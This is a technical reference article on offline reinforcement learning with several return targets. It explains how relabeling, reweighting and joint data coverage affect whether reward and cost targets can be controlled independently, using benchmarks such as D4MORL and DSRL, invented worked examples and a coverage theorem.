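# Relabeling and recombining offline data so that several return targets can be set independently

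## Policies with several targets and the data they learn from

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, to make a series of decisions that earn reward. At each step the agent observes a *state* (for a simulated robot, its joint angles and velocities), chooses an *action* (the torques at its joints) and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings of other policies, without trying out actions during training. This suits fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

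Many tasks have more than one measure of success, such as a robot's speed and its safety. Researchers can train a single policy that takes the desired amount of each quantity as an input, so that the user can set the trade-off after training. Whether the user can set these targets independently depends on the recorded data. If every fast run was also dangerous, the policy has no example of behavior that is both fast and safe, and the two targets in effect act as one. Some methods try to get around this by *relabeling*, which means attaching new targets or preferences to recorded behavior without changing its states and actions. Other methods build new trajectories from parts of recorded ones.

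### Returns, costs and preferences

A *trajectory* is the record of one episode's states, actions, rewards and (where the task has them) costs, from step 1 to the last step $T$. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards. With several objectives, the reward at each step is a vector with one entry per objective, so the return is a vector too.

Safety tasks handle the second quantity differently. Each step carries a cost $c_t \geq 0$ that records violations, such as leaving a permitted area, and the sum of the costs is the *cost return*. The aim is then

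$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \leq \kappa,$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the return and the cost return of trajectory $\tau$, and $\kappa$ is the limit. More reward is always better. Cost only has to stay under the line.

The *return-to-go* at step $t$ is the total reward from that step through the final step $T$, $R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, and the *cost-to-go* is the same sum over costs.

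A user who cannot name a target return for each objective may still know which objectives matter more. A *preference vector* $\omega$ holds non-negative weights that sum to one, and the weighted sum $\omega \cdot r$ turns a reward vector into a single number. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) aims to maximize the expected weighted return for every $\omega$. *AETDICE* (2026) points out that most offline methods rely on the weighted sum, although it cannot express a wish for fairness, balance or low risk.

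When objectives conflict, no single trajectory is best. The *Pareto frontier of a dataset* consists of the trajectories that no other trajectory in the dataset beats on one objective without doing worse on another. With one reward and one cost, it becomes a curve that gives, for each limit $\kappa$, the highest return among trajectories whose cost return is at most $\kappa$. The curve never falls as $\kappa$ grows, since a looser limit only admits more trajectories. It describes only the recorded trajectories. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the fronts they extract from data need not be optimal in the environment itself.

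### Asking for a return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated control as a prediction problem in *Decision Transformer*. They represented each trajectory as a sequence containing the return-to-go, state and action at each step, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict the recorded action from the return-to-go, the state and recent history. This general approach is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*, and it also works with simpler networks.

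During training, the return-to-go is the sum of the rewards that followed in the recording. At deployment there are no later rewards to add up yet, so the user supplies the number. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the return-to-go stored in the dataset and the *target* requested at run time. This distinction is useful because relabeling addresses the gap between the two.

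The target then falls by the reward each action earns. If the user asks for 100 and the first action earns 3, the network's next input is 97, and so on until the episode ends. Using this single target, Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and found it highly correlated with the achieved return on every task, with a nearly perfect match on some (the game Pong and two simulated walking robots).

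*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost-to-go as an input alongside the reward-to-go. A user who wants 80 more reward at a cost of at most 10 sets these inputs to 80 and 10. Each step's reward and cost are then subtracted from them, so after a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, they become 78 and 9.

The extra input does not do the job alone. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary Decision Transformer with a cost input on five robot tasks and divided the cost it ran up by the limit, so that anything above 1 is a violation. The average was 4.42. On Car-Run, where a car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries, it was 11.83, and the car also collected more reward than any recorded trajectory had. Having the limit among its inputs did not keep the policy under it. (Their full method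 adds relabeled trajectories and a randomized policy.)

### Asking for a trade-off

The alternative is to condition the policy on a preference $\omega$, which sets the exchange rate between objectives. Unlike a return target, a preference does not specify an outcome, so the user need not know which outcomes the robot can reach.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues' PEDA agents and Yang and colleagues' policy take both a preference vector and a vector of returns-to-go. When Zhu and colleagues fed in the preference as a separate item in the sequence, the predicted actions correlated only weakly with it, so they attached it to every state, action and return instead. These policies still need a return target, which PEDA predicts from the preference.

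All these policies learn by imitation. They receive the label as part of the input and are trained to output the recorded action, so relabeling assumes that the recorded action suits the new request. A *critic*, or value function, estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a policy trained against it can favor actions other than the recorded one. Giving a critic a new preference only re-weights the recorded rewards, so it does not assume that the recorded action was a good one.

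### Why the quantities move together

Zhu and colleagues also built D4MORL, the standard dataset for this kind of work. It holds 1.8 million trajectories from six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. Several tasks have speed and energy saving as objectives, while MO-Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, has running and jumping. The procedure for generating the data is public, so one can trace how the correlations arose.

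Some correlations between returns come from a shared physical cause. In the MO-HalfCheetah task, the speed reward is forward velocity, capped at 4, plus a bonus of 1 for surviving the step. The energy reward is 4 minus the sum of the squared actions, plus the same bonus. Larger actions tend to raise the speed reward and always lower the energy reward. The bonus makes the two returns rise or fall together, since a robot that falls over early loses some of both. MO-Hopper also includes a survival bonus in both objectives, and its clumsier recordings last 388 steps on average, against 500 for the skilled ones. A dataset can therefore have a negative correlation among skilled runs and a positive one between skilled and clumsy runs.

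Reward and cost can depend directly on the same variable. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a group of velocity tasks in which the agent earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost once its velocity passes a threshold, so above the threshold velocity affects both total reward and total cost.

The *behavior policy*, meaning the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data, adds correlations of its own. For D4MORL it is an ensemble that an earlier algorithm had trained, with each member tuned to one trade-off: roughly 70 members for MO-Ant, 2,445 for the three-objective hopper. To record a trajectory, Zhu and colleagues draw a preference, find the closest member, run it for up to 500 steps and store the result together with the preference. Closeness depends on each member's share of return,

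$$\hat{\omega}_i = \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j},$$

where $G_i$ is its expected return on objective $i$. A member that earns 300 and 100 stands for the preference (0.75, 0.25). The consequence is easy to miss. The preference label and the ratio of the returns carry nearly the same information, so a policy that takes both as inputs has few training examples in which they disagree.

D4MORL comes in an expert and an amateur version. The expert set follows the chosen member exactly. For the amateur set, Zhu and colleagues multiply the expert's action by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65 at about 65 percent of steps. In MO-Swimmer, the actions at the remaining steps are fully random. The noise widens the range of returns, but mostly by adding combinations that expert trajectories beat and that users would have no reason to request. Few trajectories in either set lie on the frontier. For MO-Ant,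 Yang and colleagues count 102 in the expert set and 65 in the amateur set, out of tens of thousands.

Zhu and colleagues leave out preferences they consider physically implausible. For example, a hopper cannot run without leaving the floor, so a weight of 100 percent on running never occurs. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, a replication study, plotted the preferences in D4MORL and found that their spread differs from task to task for this reason. Zhu and colleagues sample the plausible range either uniformly ("high entropy") or with medium or strong concentration around the middle, to get trajectories in which the objectives compete. With two objectives, their formula for the most concentrated version puts practically every weight between one third and two thirds, so a nine-to-one preference for speed falls outside the training set.

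In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that real datasets miss whole regions of preference because they come from users with their own habits. To imitate this, they make two kinds of dataset from D4MORL, each with 30 percent of the data removed. "Shattered" sets have gaps inside the range of preferences, and "Narrow" sets cover a smaller range.

The usual benchmark for reward and cost is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators, two for robots and one for driving. To reduce the correlation between reward and cost, the collectors trained expert policies under many different cost limits, plotted every trajectory by its total cost and total reward, and thinned out the crowded parts of the plot. Thinning makes the data more even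 across the regions the experts reached, but it can't fill regions that no expert reached. The remaining data often include trajectories with high reward and high cost, which the benchmark's designers describe as tempting for a learner. The designers also supply filters that make the data worse, including one that discards trajectories with low cost and high reward to mimic a collector who was too cautious or too reckless.

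### Two scores

Researchers usually evaluate a multi-objective policy by running it under many preferences and scoring the resulting set $F$ of average return vectors. Zhu and colleagues used 501 evenly spaced preferences in their two-objective tests.

*Hypervolume* measures how much of the outcome space the set dominates. Fix a reference point $y_0$, some poor outcome such as (0, 0). Then

$$\mathrm{HV}(F) = \text{volume of } \{\, y : y_0 \leq y \leq G \text{ for some } G \in F \,\}.$$

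If a policy reaches (4, 1) under one preference and (2, 3) under another, the two rectangles have areas 4 and 6 and overlap by 2, so the hypervolume is 8. A third outcome of (1, 1) would not increase the hypervolume.

*Expected utility* asks how well off an average user would be:

$$\mathrm{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\max_{G \in F} \, \omega \cdot G\big].$$

For the same two outcomes, the measure equals 3 if all weights are equally likely. It requires an assumption about users' preferences. Zhu and colleagues named the measure but left it out, saying they could not collect feedback from users.

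Hypervolume does fall when preferences are missing from the data. On amateur MO-HalfCheetah data, one PEDA agent's hypervolume fell from 5.77 million with uniform preferences to 4.80 million with the most concentrated ones. The behavior policy's hypervolume fell further, from 5.68 million to 4.21 million, so the agent made up part of the loss.

Neither formula measures whether the user got what he asked for. If the two outcomes above were swapped, so that each preference produced the result meant for the other, both scores would stay the same. This happens at least partly in practice. On the Shattered expert data for MO-Hopper, Yang and colleagues report nearly equal hypervolumes for MODULI and an early version of their own policy (20.7 million and 20.1 million). But on a separate score from 0 to 1 that compares each outcome with the requested preference, the same two policies got 0.43 and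 0.92. Yang and colleagues devised that score themselves, but the gap is too large to ignore. D4MORL may also be a lenient test, because Adema and colleagues found that plain imitation, done well, yields Pareto-efficient policies on many of its datasets, including amateur ones.

### Requests outside the data

A user can ask for a combination of targets that the data lack. Suppose the best recorded trajectory with a cost of 10 or less earned 60, and a user sets the return target to 80 and the cost target to 10. The network will still produce an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a return target far above the data an extrapolation request, and notes that the training objective does not constrain what the policy does with it. The two targets also conflict. The policy might reach 80 and break the cost limit, or keep to the limit and earn 60, and Liu and colleagues,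 who built the Constrained Decision Transformer around this problem, say that it is hard to determine which. The user also cannot tell from the recordings whether the combination is missing because nobody happened to collect it or because the robot cannot do it.

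## Independent labels, joint coverage and independent control

"Decorrelating" reward and cost can mean three different things, and having one of them does not guarantee the others.

*Label independence* means that knowing a training example's reward label does not help predict its cost label. A programmer can easily achieve this by shuffling the labels.

*Joint coverage* is the probability that the behavior policy, which produced the recordings, achieves a given combination of returns from a given state, such as a reward of 80 with a cost of 2. A dataset can cover both values without covering the combination, for example if half the recordings have a reward of 80 and the other half have a cost of 2, but none have both. Coverage gets thinner as objectives are added because the number of combinations grows exponentially. With ten levels per objective, two objectives have 100 combinations and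 five have 100,000. Yang and colleagues name this thin coverage as one of the problems their policy has to overcome.

A trained policy has *independent control* if changing one target changes the matching achieved return and leaves the others unchanged. This is the user's goal, and independent labels and joint coverage matter only as far as they help achieve it.

### A table of responses

Independent control needs a measure. The one used here is original to this reference, although research on language models has produced close relatives of it. Let $z$ be the list of targets and $J_i(z)$ the average return $i$ that the policy achieves when a user asks for $z$. Raise target $j$ by an amount $\delta$, keep the other targets fixed, and compute

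$$M_{ij}(z) = \frac{J_i(z \text{ with } z_j + \delta) - J_i(z)}{\delta}.$$

With one reward and one cost, this gives four numbers:

| | Reward target raised by 1 | Cost target raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in achieved reward | ideally 1 | ideally 0 |
| Change in achieved cost | ideally 0 | ideally 1 |

If the cost target is a limit, the bottom right entry can be below 1, because a policy doesn't have to reach the limit.

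All four entries are needed to assess control. A policy that ignores its return targets has zeros off the diagonal only because all its entries are zero. Correlation between requested and achieved return can't replace the diagonal entries because it doesn't measure how much the achieved return changes. A policy that delivers 1 extra unit of reward for every 10 requested has a correlation of 1 but a diagonal entry of 0.1.

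The entries also depend on the starting request. A car driving well below its safe speed can earn more reward without increasing its cost. Once it reaches the best trade-off the environment allows, earning more reward requires more cost, so no policy can control the two independently there.

### The policy that unlimited data produce

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any rule, the best solution in return-conditioned supervised learning is to copy the frequencies. Among all recorded visits to a state $s$ that carry the label $z$, the network learns how often each action $a$ occurred. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behavior policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\beta$ for probabilities in its recordings. Bayes' rule then turns the learned frequencies into

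$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(z \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(z \mid s)}.$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derived this formula for a single return in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended it to a pair of reward and cost targets in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The learned policy starts from how often each action was taken in the recorded data and shifts probability toward the actions that more often led to the requested pair.

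Suppose that in some state the recorded drivers braked 10 percent of the time and coasted the rest. Braking led to the requested pair in 41 percent of cases, and coasting led to it in 1 percent. The pair therefore followed 5 percent of visits to that state (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01), and the learned policy brakes with probability 0.1 × 0.41 / 0.05 = 0.82.

If no recording produced the pair from this state, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for continuous returns and requires it to hold only where it is well defined. Elsewhere, the data do not determine what the policy does. Low coverage causes problems well before it reaches zero. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between targets and outcomes that loosens as joint coverage shrinks.

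With relabeled data the same formula holds, but $P_\beta(z \mid s, a)$ now means the share of training examples with state $s$ and action $a$ that carry the label $z$, whatever those examples actually achieved. Suppose a programmer draws the labels by lottery. A label of 80 is then equally likely after every action, so $P_\beta(z \mid s, a) = P_\beta(z \mid s)$, the fraction equals 1, and

$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s).$$

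A label drawn independently of the trajectory carries no information about the action, so the policy learns to ignore it. The targets are then independent of each other, but changing them does not change what the policy does.

Most labels fall somewhere between useless and decisive, and Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows how much a label can change the policy. He studies policies that imitate only the actions in successful trajectories. For each state, he defines the *action-influence* as the variance of the success probability across the behavior policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean. He proves that this equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the behavior policy. In his example, a gambler chooses at random between two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Imitating the winning pulls means choosing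 the better machine 50.5 percent of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1 percent of the possible improvement.

Russo's result applies to targets if "success" means "carries the label $z$". It gives a test that requires no new episodes, because the change in the policy can be computed from action probabilities. If those probabilities are the same for every label, the label has no effect on the policy's actions.

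The action-influence is also zero wherever the behavior policy always takes the same action. This matters for transformers, which condition on the recent history as well as the current state. If several deterministic policies produced the data, a few steps of history may be enough to identify which one was running. The next action is then certain, so the target adds no information about it. In such a dataset, the target can affect the policy's actions only during the opening steps.

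The same problem arises when inputs nearly duplicate each other. For a policy trained on D4MORL, the preference adds little information about the action beyond what the returns-to-go already provide. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues' policies at first responded so weakly to the preference.

### A dataset of 100 trajectories

A small example shows how independent labels, joint coverage and independent control differ. The dataset is invented, and the arithmetic is original to this reference. The environment is deterministic, all trajectories start in the same state, and the first action determines everything that follows.

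**Rare combinations.** Suppose that of 100 trajectories, 45 have reward 20 and cost 2, 45 have reward 80 and cost 8, 5 have reward 20 and cost 8, and 5 have reward 80 and cost 2. The correlation between reward and cost is 0.8, but all four combinations occur. A policy that follows the formula exactly therefore has independent control, because it delivers whichever combination the user requests.

Reweighting can remove the correlation. Give each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, so that a trajectory from a rare group counts 5 and one from a common group counts 0.56. The correlation falls to 0. The usual measure of the price is the *effective sample size*,

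$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of trajectory $k$. It gives the number of equally weighted trajectories that would yield an average of the same precision. Here it equals 36, so the reweighted dataset is worth about a third of the original. Thinning out the crowded groups, as Liu and colleagues did, is harsher. Keeping 5 from each group leaves 20.

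The gain from reweighting is smaller than it looks. All trajectories with the same pair of returns receive the same weight, so at the first step the weights cancel out of the formula and the ideal policy does not change. Reweighting helps a real network, which might otherwise fit the rare groups poorly because they contribute so little to its training error, but the dataset still has only five trajectories with reward 80 and cost 2. If one of those five is a fluke, reweighting gives it nine times the weight of a common trajectory. With only one trajectory in each rare group and 49 in each common one, the effective sample size drops to about 8, and if a group is empty, reweighting cannot help it at all.

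Some weighting schemes do not decorrelate at all. Bai and colleagues multiply each trajectory's contribution to the training error by

$$W_\tau = \exp(\alpha R(\tau)) \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(\gamma(c_{\lim} - C(\tau))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength and $c_{\lim}$ is a reference cost. The first factor grows with reward, and the second drops from near 1 toward 0 as the cost passes the reference. A product of one factor for reward and one for cost can't make the two independent if they were dependent before. In the example, high cost is nine times as common as low cost among trajectories with reward 80, and nine times rarer among those with reward 20. Weights of this form can change both ratios, but one will always be 81 times the other, and independence requires them to be equal. Bai and colleagues had a different aim, which was to favor trajectories with high reward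 and low cost. Their method beat the Constrained Decision Transformer on average in all three groups of DSRL tasks, with more reward and less cost, but it also adds value estimates and a cost penalty, so those averages don't isolate the effect of the weights.

**Missing combinations.** Suppose the dataset contains only 50 slow trajectories with reward 20 and cost 2, and 50 fast ones with reward 80 and cost 8, so the correlation between reward and cost is 1. Adding 50 copies of the slow trajectories, labeled with reward 80 and cost 2, lowers the correlation between the labels to 0.5. Adding another 50 slow copies, labeled with reward 20 and cost 8, lowers it to 0. Each of the four label pairs now appears 50 times, and the two targets are independent.

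The behavior has not changed, and there are still only two outcomes. The policy earns 80 when both targets are high, and the other three labels lead to the slow outcome.

**Random labels.** Go back to the 50 slow and 50 fast trajectories and draw each one's label at random from the four pairs. The correlation is again 0, apart from the luck of the draw. The policy ignores the label, goes fast half the time, and averages a reward of 50 and a cost of 5 whatever the user requests. No single episode has that outcome. (A network that predicts one average action, as the original Decision Transformer does for continuous actions, might do something that is neither slow nor fast.)

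| Requested (reward, cost) | Achieved, rare combinations | Achieved, missing combinations relabeled | Achieved on average, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 2) | (20, 2) | (20, 2) | (50, 5) |
| (80, 8) | (80, 8) | (80, 8) | (50, 5) |
| (80, 2) | (80, 2) | (20, 2) | (50, 5) |
| (20, 8) | (20, 8) | (20, 2) | (50, 5) |
| Label correlation | 0.8, or 0 after reweighting | 0 | 0 |

The response table shows a difference that is not visible in the label correlation. In the relabeled dataset, raising either target alone from a request for (20, 2) has no effect, so all four entries are zero. Raising the reward target from 20 to 80 in a request for (20, 8) increases the achieved reward by 60 and the achieved cost by 6, even though the cost target stays the same. Raising only the cost target from 2 to 8 in a request for (80, 2) produces the same increases, so the user cannot control reward and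 cost separately.

No choice of labels, whether hindsight, random or anything else, can fix this, because relabeling alone adds no new behavior to the data. The ideal policy can only vary how often it goes fast. If it does so with probability $p$, the average reward is $20 + 60p$ and the average cost is $2 + 6p$. The two targets can only affect behavior by changing $p$, so any change in average reward brings a tenth as much change in average cost.

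Relabeling does determine which recorded behavior the policy learns for a request that has no match in the data. In the relabeled dataset, (80, 2) is attached to slow, low-cost trajectories. Attaching it to the fast trajectories would have made the labels look just as independent, but the resulting policy would have exceeded the cost limit. Russo's measure is 1/3 for this label. A value above zero shows that the label has an effect, but not that the effect is the one the label specifies.

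A real network does not store a separate answer for every label, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a small, well-structured class of policies can use low-return trajectories to inform its behavior at high returns. If the slow runs contain good steering and the fast runs good acceleration, a network might combine them when a user asks for (80, 2). The original data do little to determine whether it will, because the two targets always rise together and many different rules fit equally well. Relabeling discourages the combination, since every slow copy labeled (80, 2) penalizes the network for going faster. A method that relies on generalization might do better without those copies, but it would risk breaking the limit.

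The other possibility is to join parts of different trajectories. The example has only one decision, so this cannot happen there, but it may be possible in longer episodes. However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on returns cannot join these parts in general.

### Moving one target at a time

A few robot experiments measure parts of the response table. Liu and colleagues held the cost target of their Constrained Decision Transformer fixed and raised the reward target. The achieved reward rose and then leveled off. In a version trained without relabeled trajectories, raising the reward target also raised the achieved cost, which eventually exceeded the limit. With relabeling, the cost stayed under the limit even for very large reward targets.

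This is a success for safety, and it resembles the relabeled toy dataset. Raising the reward target beyond the level that the policy can reach safely adds neither cost nor reward, so the unwanted entry in the table and the diagonal entry that the user wanted are both zero. No better result is possible if the environment can't satisfy the request. However, the curves look the same if the environment can satisfy it but the dataset has no example, and in that case the user loses achievable reward.

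Liu and colleagues also fixed the reward target and varied the cost target. The achieved cost followed the target closely and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest cost in the data, the curves leveled off. For comparison, they trained a simpler imitator that takes only a cost target. It adapted reasonably well to targets inside the recorded range, but beyond that range its cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward fell sharply on other tasks.

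Wachi and colleagues got less encouraging results from the same type of policy. They fixed the reward target at the return of the best trajectory in each dataset and varied the cost target. The achieved cost was above the target in one case, far below it in another, and too high in some places and too low in others in a third. Their choice of reward target may explain part of this. The best trajectory often has a high cost, so combining its return with a low cost target gives a pair with little or no coverage in the data. Wachi and colleagues describe this choice as typical practice, so many users would make it too.

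They measure the gap by running the trained policy cautiously in the real environment and fitting a statistical model of how targets map to outcomes. They then pick the targets whose predicted outcome is best within the limit. For example, if a request for a cost of 10 produces 14, a request for 7 may produce 10. This correction works when the two targets have different effects. It would fail in the relabeled toy dataset, because no pair of targets leads to a reward of 80 at a cost of 2.

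Sometimes the target has little effect even though the labels are informative. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that the Decision Transformer gives the return so little weight among its inputs that the target hardly influences the action. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) compares several newer variants and reports a consistent, significant gap between the requested and the achieved return. These findings contrast with the close match that Chen and colleagues reported on some tasks. If changing the target has little effect, either the labels carry no information about the action or the network fails to use that information. Comparing action frequencies across labels in the training data can distinguish the two explanations, at least where similar states recur often enough.

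### Correlated attributes in images and text

Robot experiments rarely vary correlation and coverage separately, but research on image generation has. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained models to draw handwritten digits in a requested color. In one training set, all combinations of digit and color were equally common. In another, all combinations occurred but some were much rarer than others, so digit and color were correlated. In a third, some combinations were missing, although every digit and every color still appeared. They then requested every combination and used classifiers to check whether each image had the right digit and color.

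| Training data | Both attributes given together | Attributes given separately and combined |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 99.98 | 98.15 |
| All combinations present, unequal | 99.98 | 86.10 |
| Some combinations missing | 33.14 | 7.40 |

The scores are percentages of correct images. When the model received both attributes together, as a policy with two targets does, correlation between the attributes did not lower the scores, but missing combinations lowered them greatly. The toy datasets showed the same difference between rare and missing combinations. This suggests that someone with a limited budget should record the missing combinations before trying to reduce the correlation.

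The right-hand column comes from a different way of generating images, in which the model computes what each attribute requires separately and then adds the two results. With this method, correlation between the attributes is enough to make the results worse. If most fours in the training data are green, what the model learns about fours includes some green, which interferes with a request for a cyan four. A designer who combined a reward-conditioned policy with a separate cost-conditioned one would have to expect the same interference.

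Robot data is harder for two reasons. Digit and color have no physical connection, so every missing combination is possible in principle, whereas a missing combination of speed and energy use may be physically impossible. A simple digit dataset also has many examples of even its rarer combinations, which a robot dataset may not. Gaudi and colleagues also propose a training penalty that pushes the model to treat the attributes as independent, and report that it helps the model generalize to unseen combinations, a problem the toy example left open. Treating the attributes as independent is safe for colored digits, but that assumption would need checking for a robot.

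The published work most similar to the response table is on rewriting text. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to change some attributes of a text and leave the rest alone. The attributes were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which simple formulas can score. They split each model's error into *miscalibration* (too much or too little change in the requested direction) and *side effects* (the share of the change that went in other directions). These correspond roughly to the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the table.

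Harder texts also tend to be more formal, and the models tended to change both attributes together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama3.3-70B, an open model that newer ones have since surpassed, to make a text harder to read and didn't mention formality, it often made the text more formal too. The model's median error was 0.404 when a request moved both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Sampling the source texts evenly or unevenly made little difference.

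The models could produce the less common combinations. When Chang and colleagues sampled several rewrites from a smaller model and kept the one closest to the request, the error fell, and it kept falling slowly up to 128 samples. These combinations had low coverage, as in the toy dataset with rare combinations, rather than no coverage.

Chang and colleagues then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, penalizing its errors and giving extra weight to underrepresented requests. On a version of the task with only difficulty and formality, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Before training, side effects were 0.114 larger for requests that moved the two attributes in opposite directions than for those that moved them in the same direction. After training, the gap was 0.005. It shrank mostly because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those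 on opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. This weakens the researchers' interpretation of the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control.

The same experiments show why a single entry of the table can mislead. A model that Chang and colleagues trained only to avoid side effects cut them from 0.147 to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Before training, the model had returned the source text unchanged for 13 percent of requests, which guarantees zero side effects. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) measures how much a model's score on one trait varies while the experimenters adjust another, which is open to the same objection. For two traits with a correlation of 0.87, the variation was 2.17 when the experimenters added one adjustment on top of the other, and 1.11 with a method that removes the overlap between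 the adjustments. Halving the interference is useful, but this doesn't measure whether the second trait still moved as far as the experimenters wanted.

Reinforcement learning also let Chang and colleagues' model try a rewrite that was harder and less formal, receive a score for it, and learn from the result. A policy trained on a fixed set of recordings can't try the fast, safe run that is missing from them.

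## What it means for a target to be achievable

A fast, safe run may be possible even if the dataset doesn't contain one. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed and incurs cost for bumping into things. The dataset has two runs, and both pass through the same doorway halfway through the episode.

| | Before the doorway | After the doorway | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | reward 40, cost 1 | reward 20, cost 6 | reward 60, cost 7 |
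| Run B | reward 10, cost 5 | reward 40, cost 1 | reward 50, cost 6 |

A target is *recorded* if some trajectory in the dataset achieved it, as run A did with (60, 7). It is *joinable* if parts of recorded trajectories add up to it. For example, the first half of A followed by the second half of B gives (80, 2), which is better than either run on both returns. It is *possible* if some policy achieves it on average in the environment, even if the dataset doesn't contain a way to reach it. A corridor that neither run used might allow (90, 0).

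A relabeled target is often unrecorded, but it may still be joinable or possible. If a programmer labels run A with (80, 2), the label suits the first half of the run. After the doorway, the remaining target is (40, 1), but the run earns only 20 at a cost of 6. A model trained on that label would learn the wrong behavior for the second half.

The example also shows why return conditioning has trouble joining trajectories. A policy that conditions only on the current state and the remaining targets will copy run B if it reaches the doorway with (40, 1) left, because only B achieved that from there. But no run is labeled (80, 2) at the start of the episode, so nothing in the data leads the policy to follow the first half of A. A transformer may also fail at the doorway, because its input includes the recent history, and in the data A's history is always followed by A's ending.

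Recordings can show that a target is joinable, provided the states at the join really match. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. The recorded state may also leave out something important, such as how much A's fast first half drained the battery.

Recordings usually can't rule out a target. Two buildings could differ only in the unused corridor, which is a shortcut in one and ends in a staircase in the other. Both would produce the same dataset, so no algorithm given only that dataset could determine whether (90, 0) is possible. Knowledge from outside the data sometimes shows whether a target is possible. In MO-HalfCheetah, the speed reward and the energy reward are each at most 5 per step, and episodes last at most 500 steps, so a target of 3,000 for either is impossible. A target of 2,500 for both is also impossible, since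 a perfect energy score requires zero torque at every step, and the robot can't run without torque.

### The coverage theorem

The main theoretical result on hitting a pair of targets comes from Bai and colleagues. It concerns the ideal policy that the formula in the previous section describes. It has three assumptions:

1. **Joint coverage.** From every starting state, the behavior policy achieves the requested pair of reward and cost with probability at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha > 0$.
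2. **Near-determinism.** Each state and action has one normal result (a reward, a cost and a next state), and the environment departs from it with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. **Consistent targets.** After each step, the remaining targets fall by exactly the reward and cost that the step produced. The countdown in the Constrained Decision Transformer does this automatically.

Let $z_R$ be the reward target, $J_R$ the average reward that the policy achieves and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Then, with rewards of at most 1 per step,

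$$z_R - J_R \;\leq\; K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $K$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. (If the target differs between starting states, $z_R$ is its average.)

The proof starts from a deterministic environment, where the sequence of actions determines the totals. There the ideal policy always achieves the requested pair, because it chooses only among action sequences that produce exactly that pair. With noise, the outcome can depart from the deterministic one at any of the $H$ steps. The formula divides by the probability of the requested pair, so an error of size $\varepsilon$ can grow to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. A single departure can also affect the rest of the episode, adding up to $H$ to the error. Multiplying this by the number of steps gives the factor $H^2$.

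In the invented dataset of 100 trajectories, a common combination such as (80, 8) had a coverage of 0.45 and a rare one such as (80, 2) had 0.05. The factor $1/\alpha + 2$ is 4.2 for the common combination and 22 for the rare one, so the rare combination's bound is about 5.2 times as large when $\varepsilon$ is above zero. That environment was deterministic, so $\varepsilon$ and both bounds were zero, which is why the ideal policy achieved the rare combination as reliably as the common one.

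Even a little noise makes the guarantee weak over long episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy cannot miss its target by more than $H$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $H$. With 500 steps, a coverage of 0.05 and $K = 1$, the environment must depart from its normal course less than once in 11,000 steps for the bound to be informative. At a coverage of 0.45, the limit is once in 2,100 steps. Real policies may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem probably doesn't guarantee much for a walking robot.

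Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proved the same bound for a single return, with the same three conditions and $K = 1$. Half of the 100 trajectories had a reward of 80, so a policy with only a reward target has a coverage of 0.5 and a factor of 4. Adding a cost target of 2 reduces the coverage to 0.05 and raises the factor to 22. Bai and colleagues note that their proof extends to more targets, each of which reduces the coverage further.

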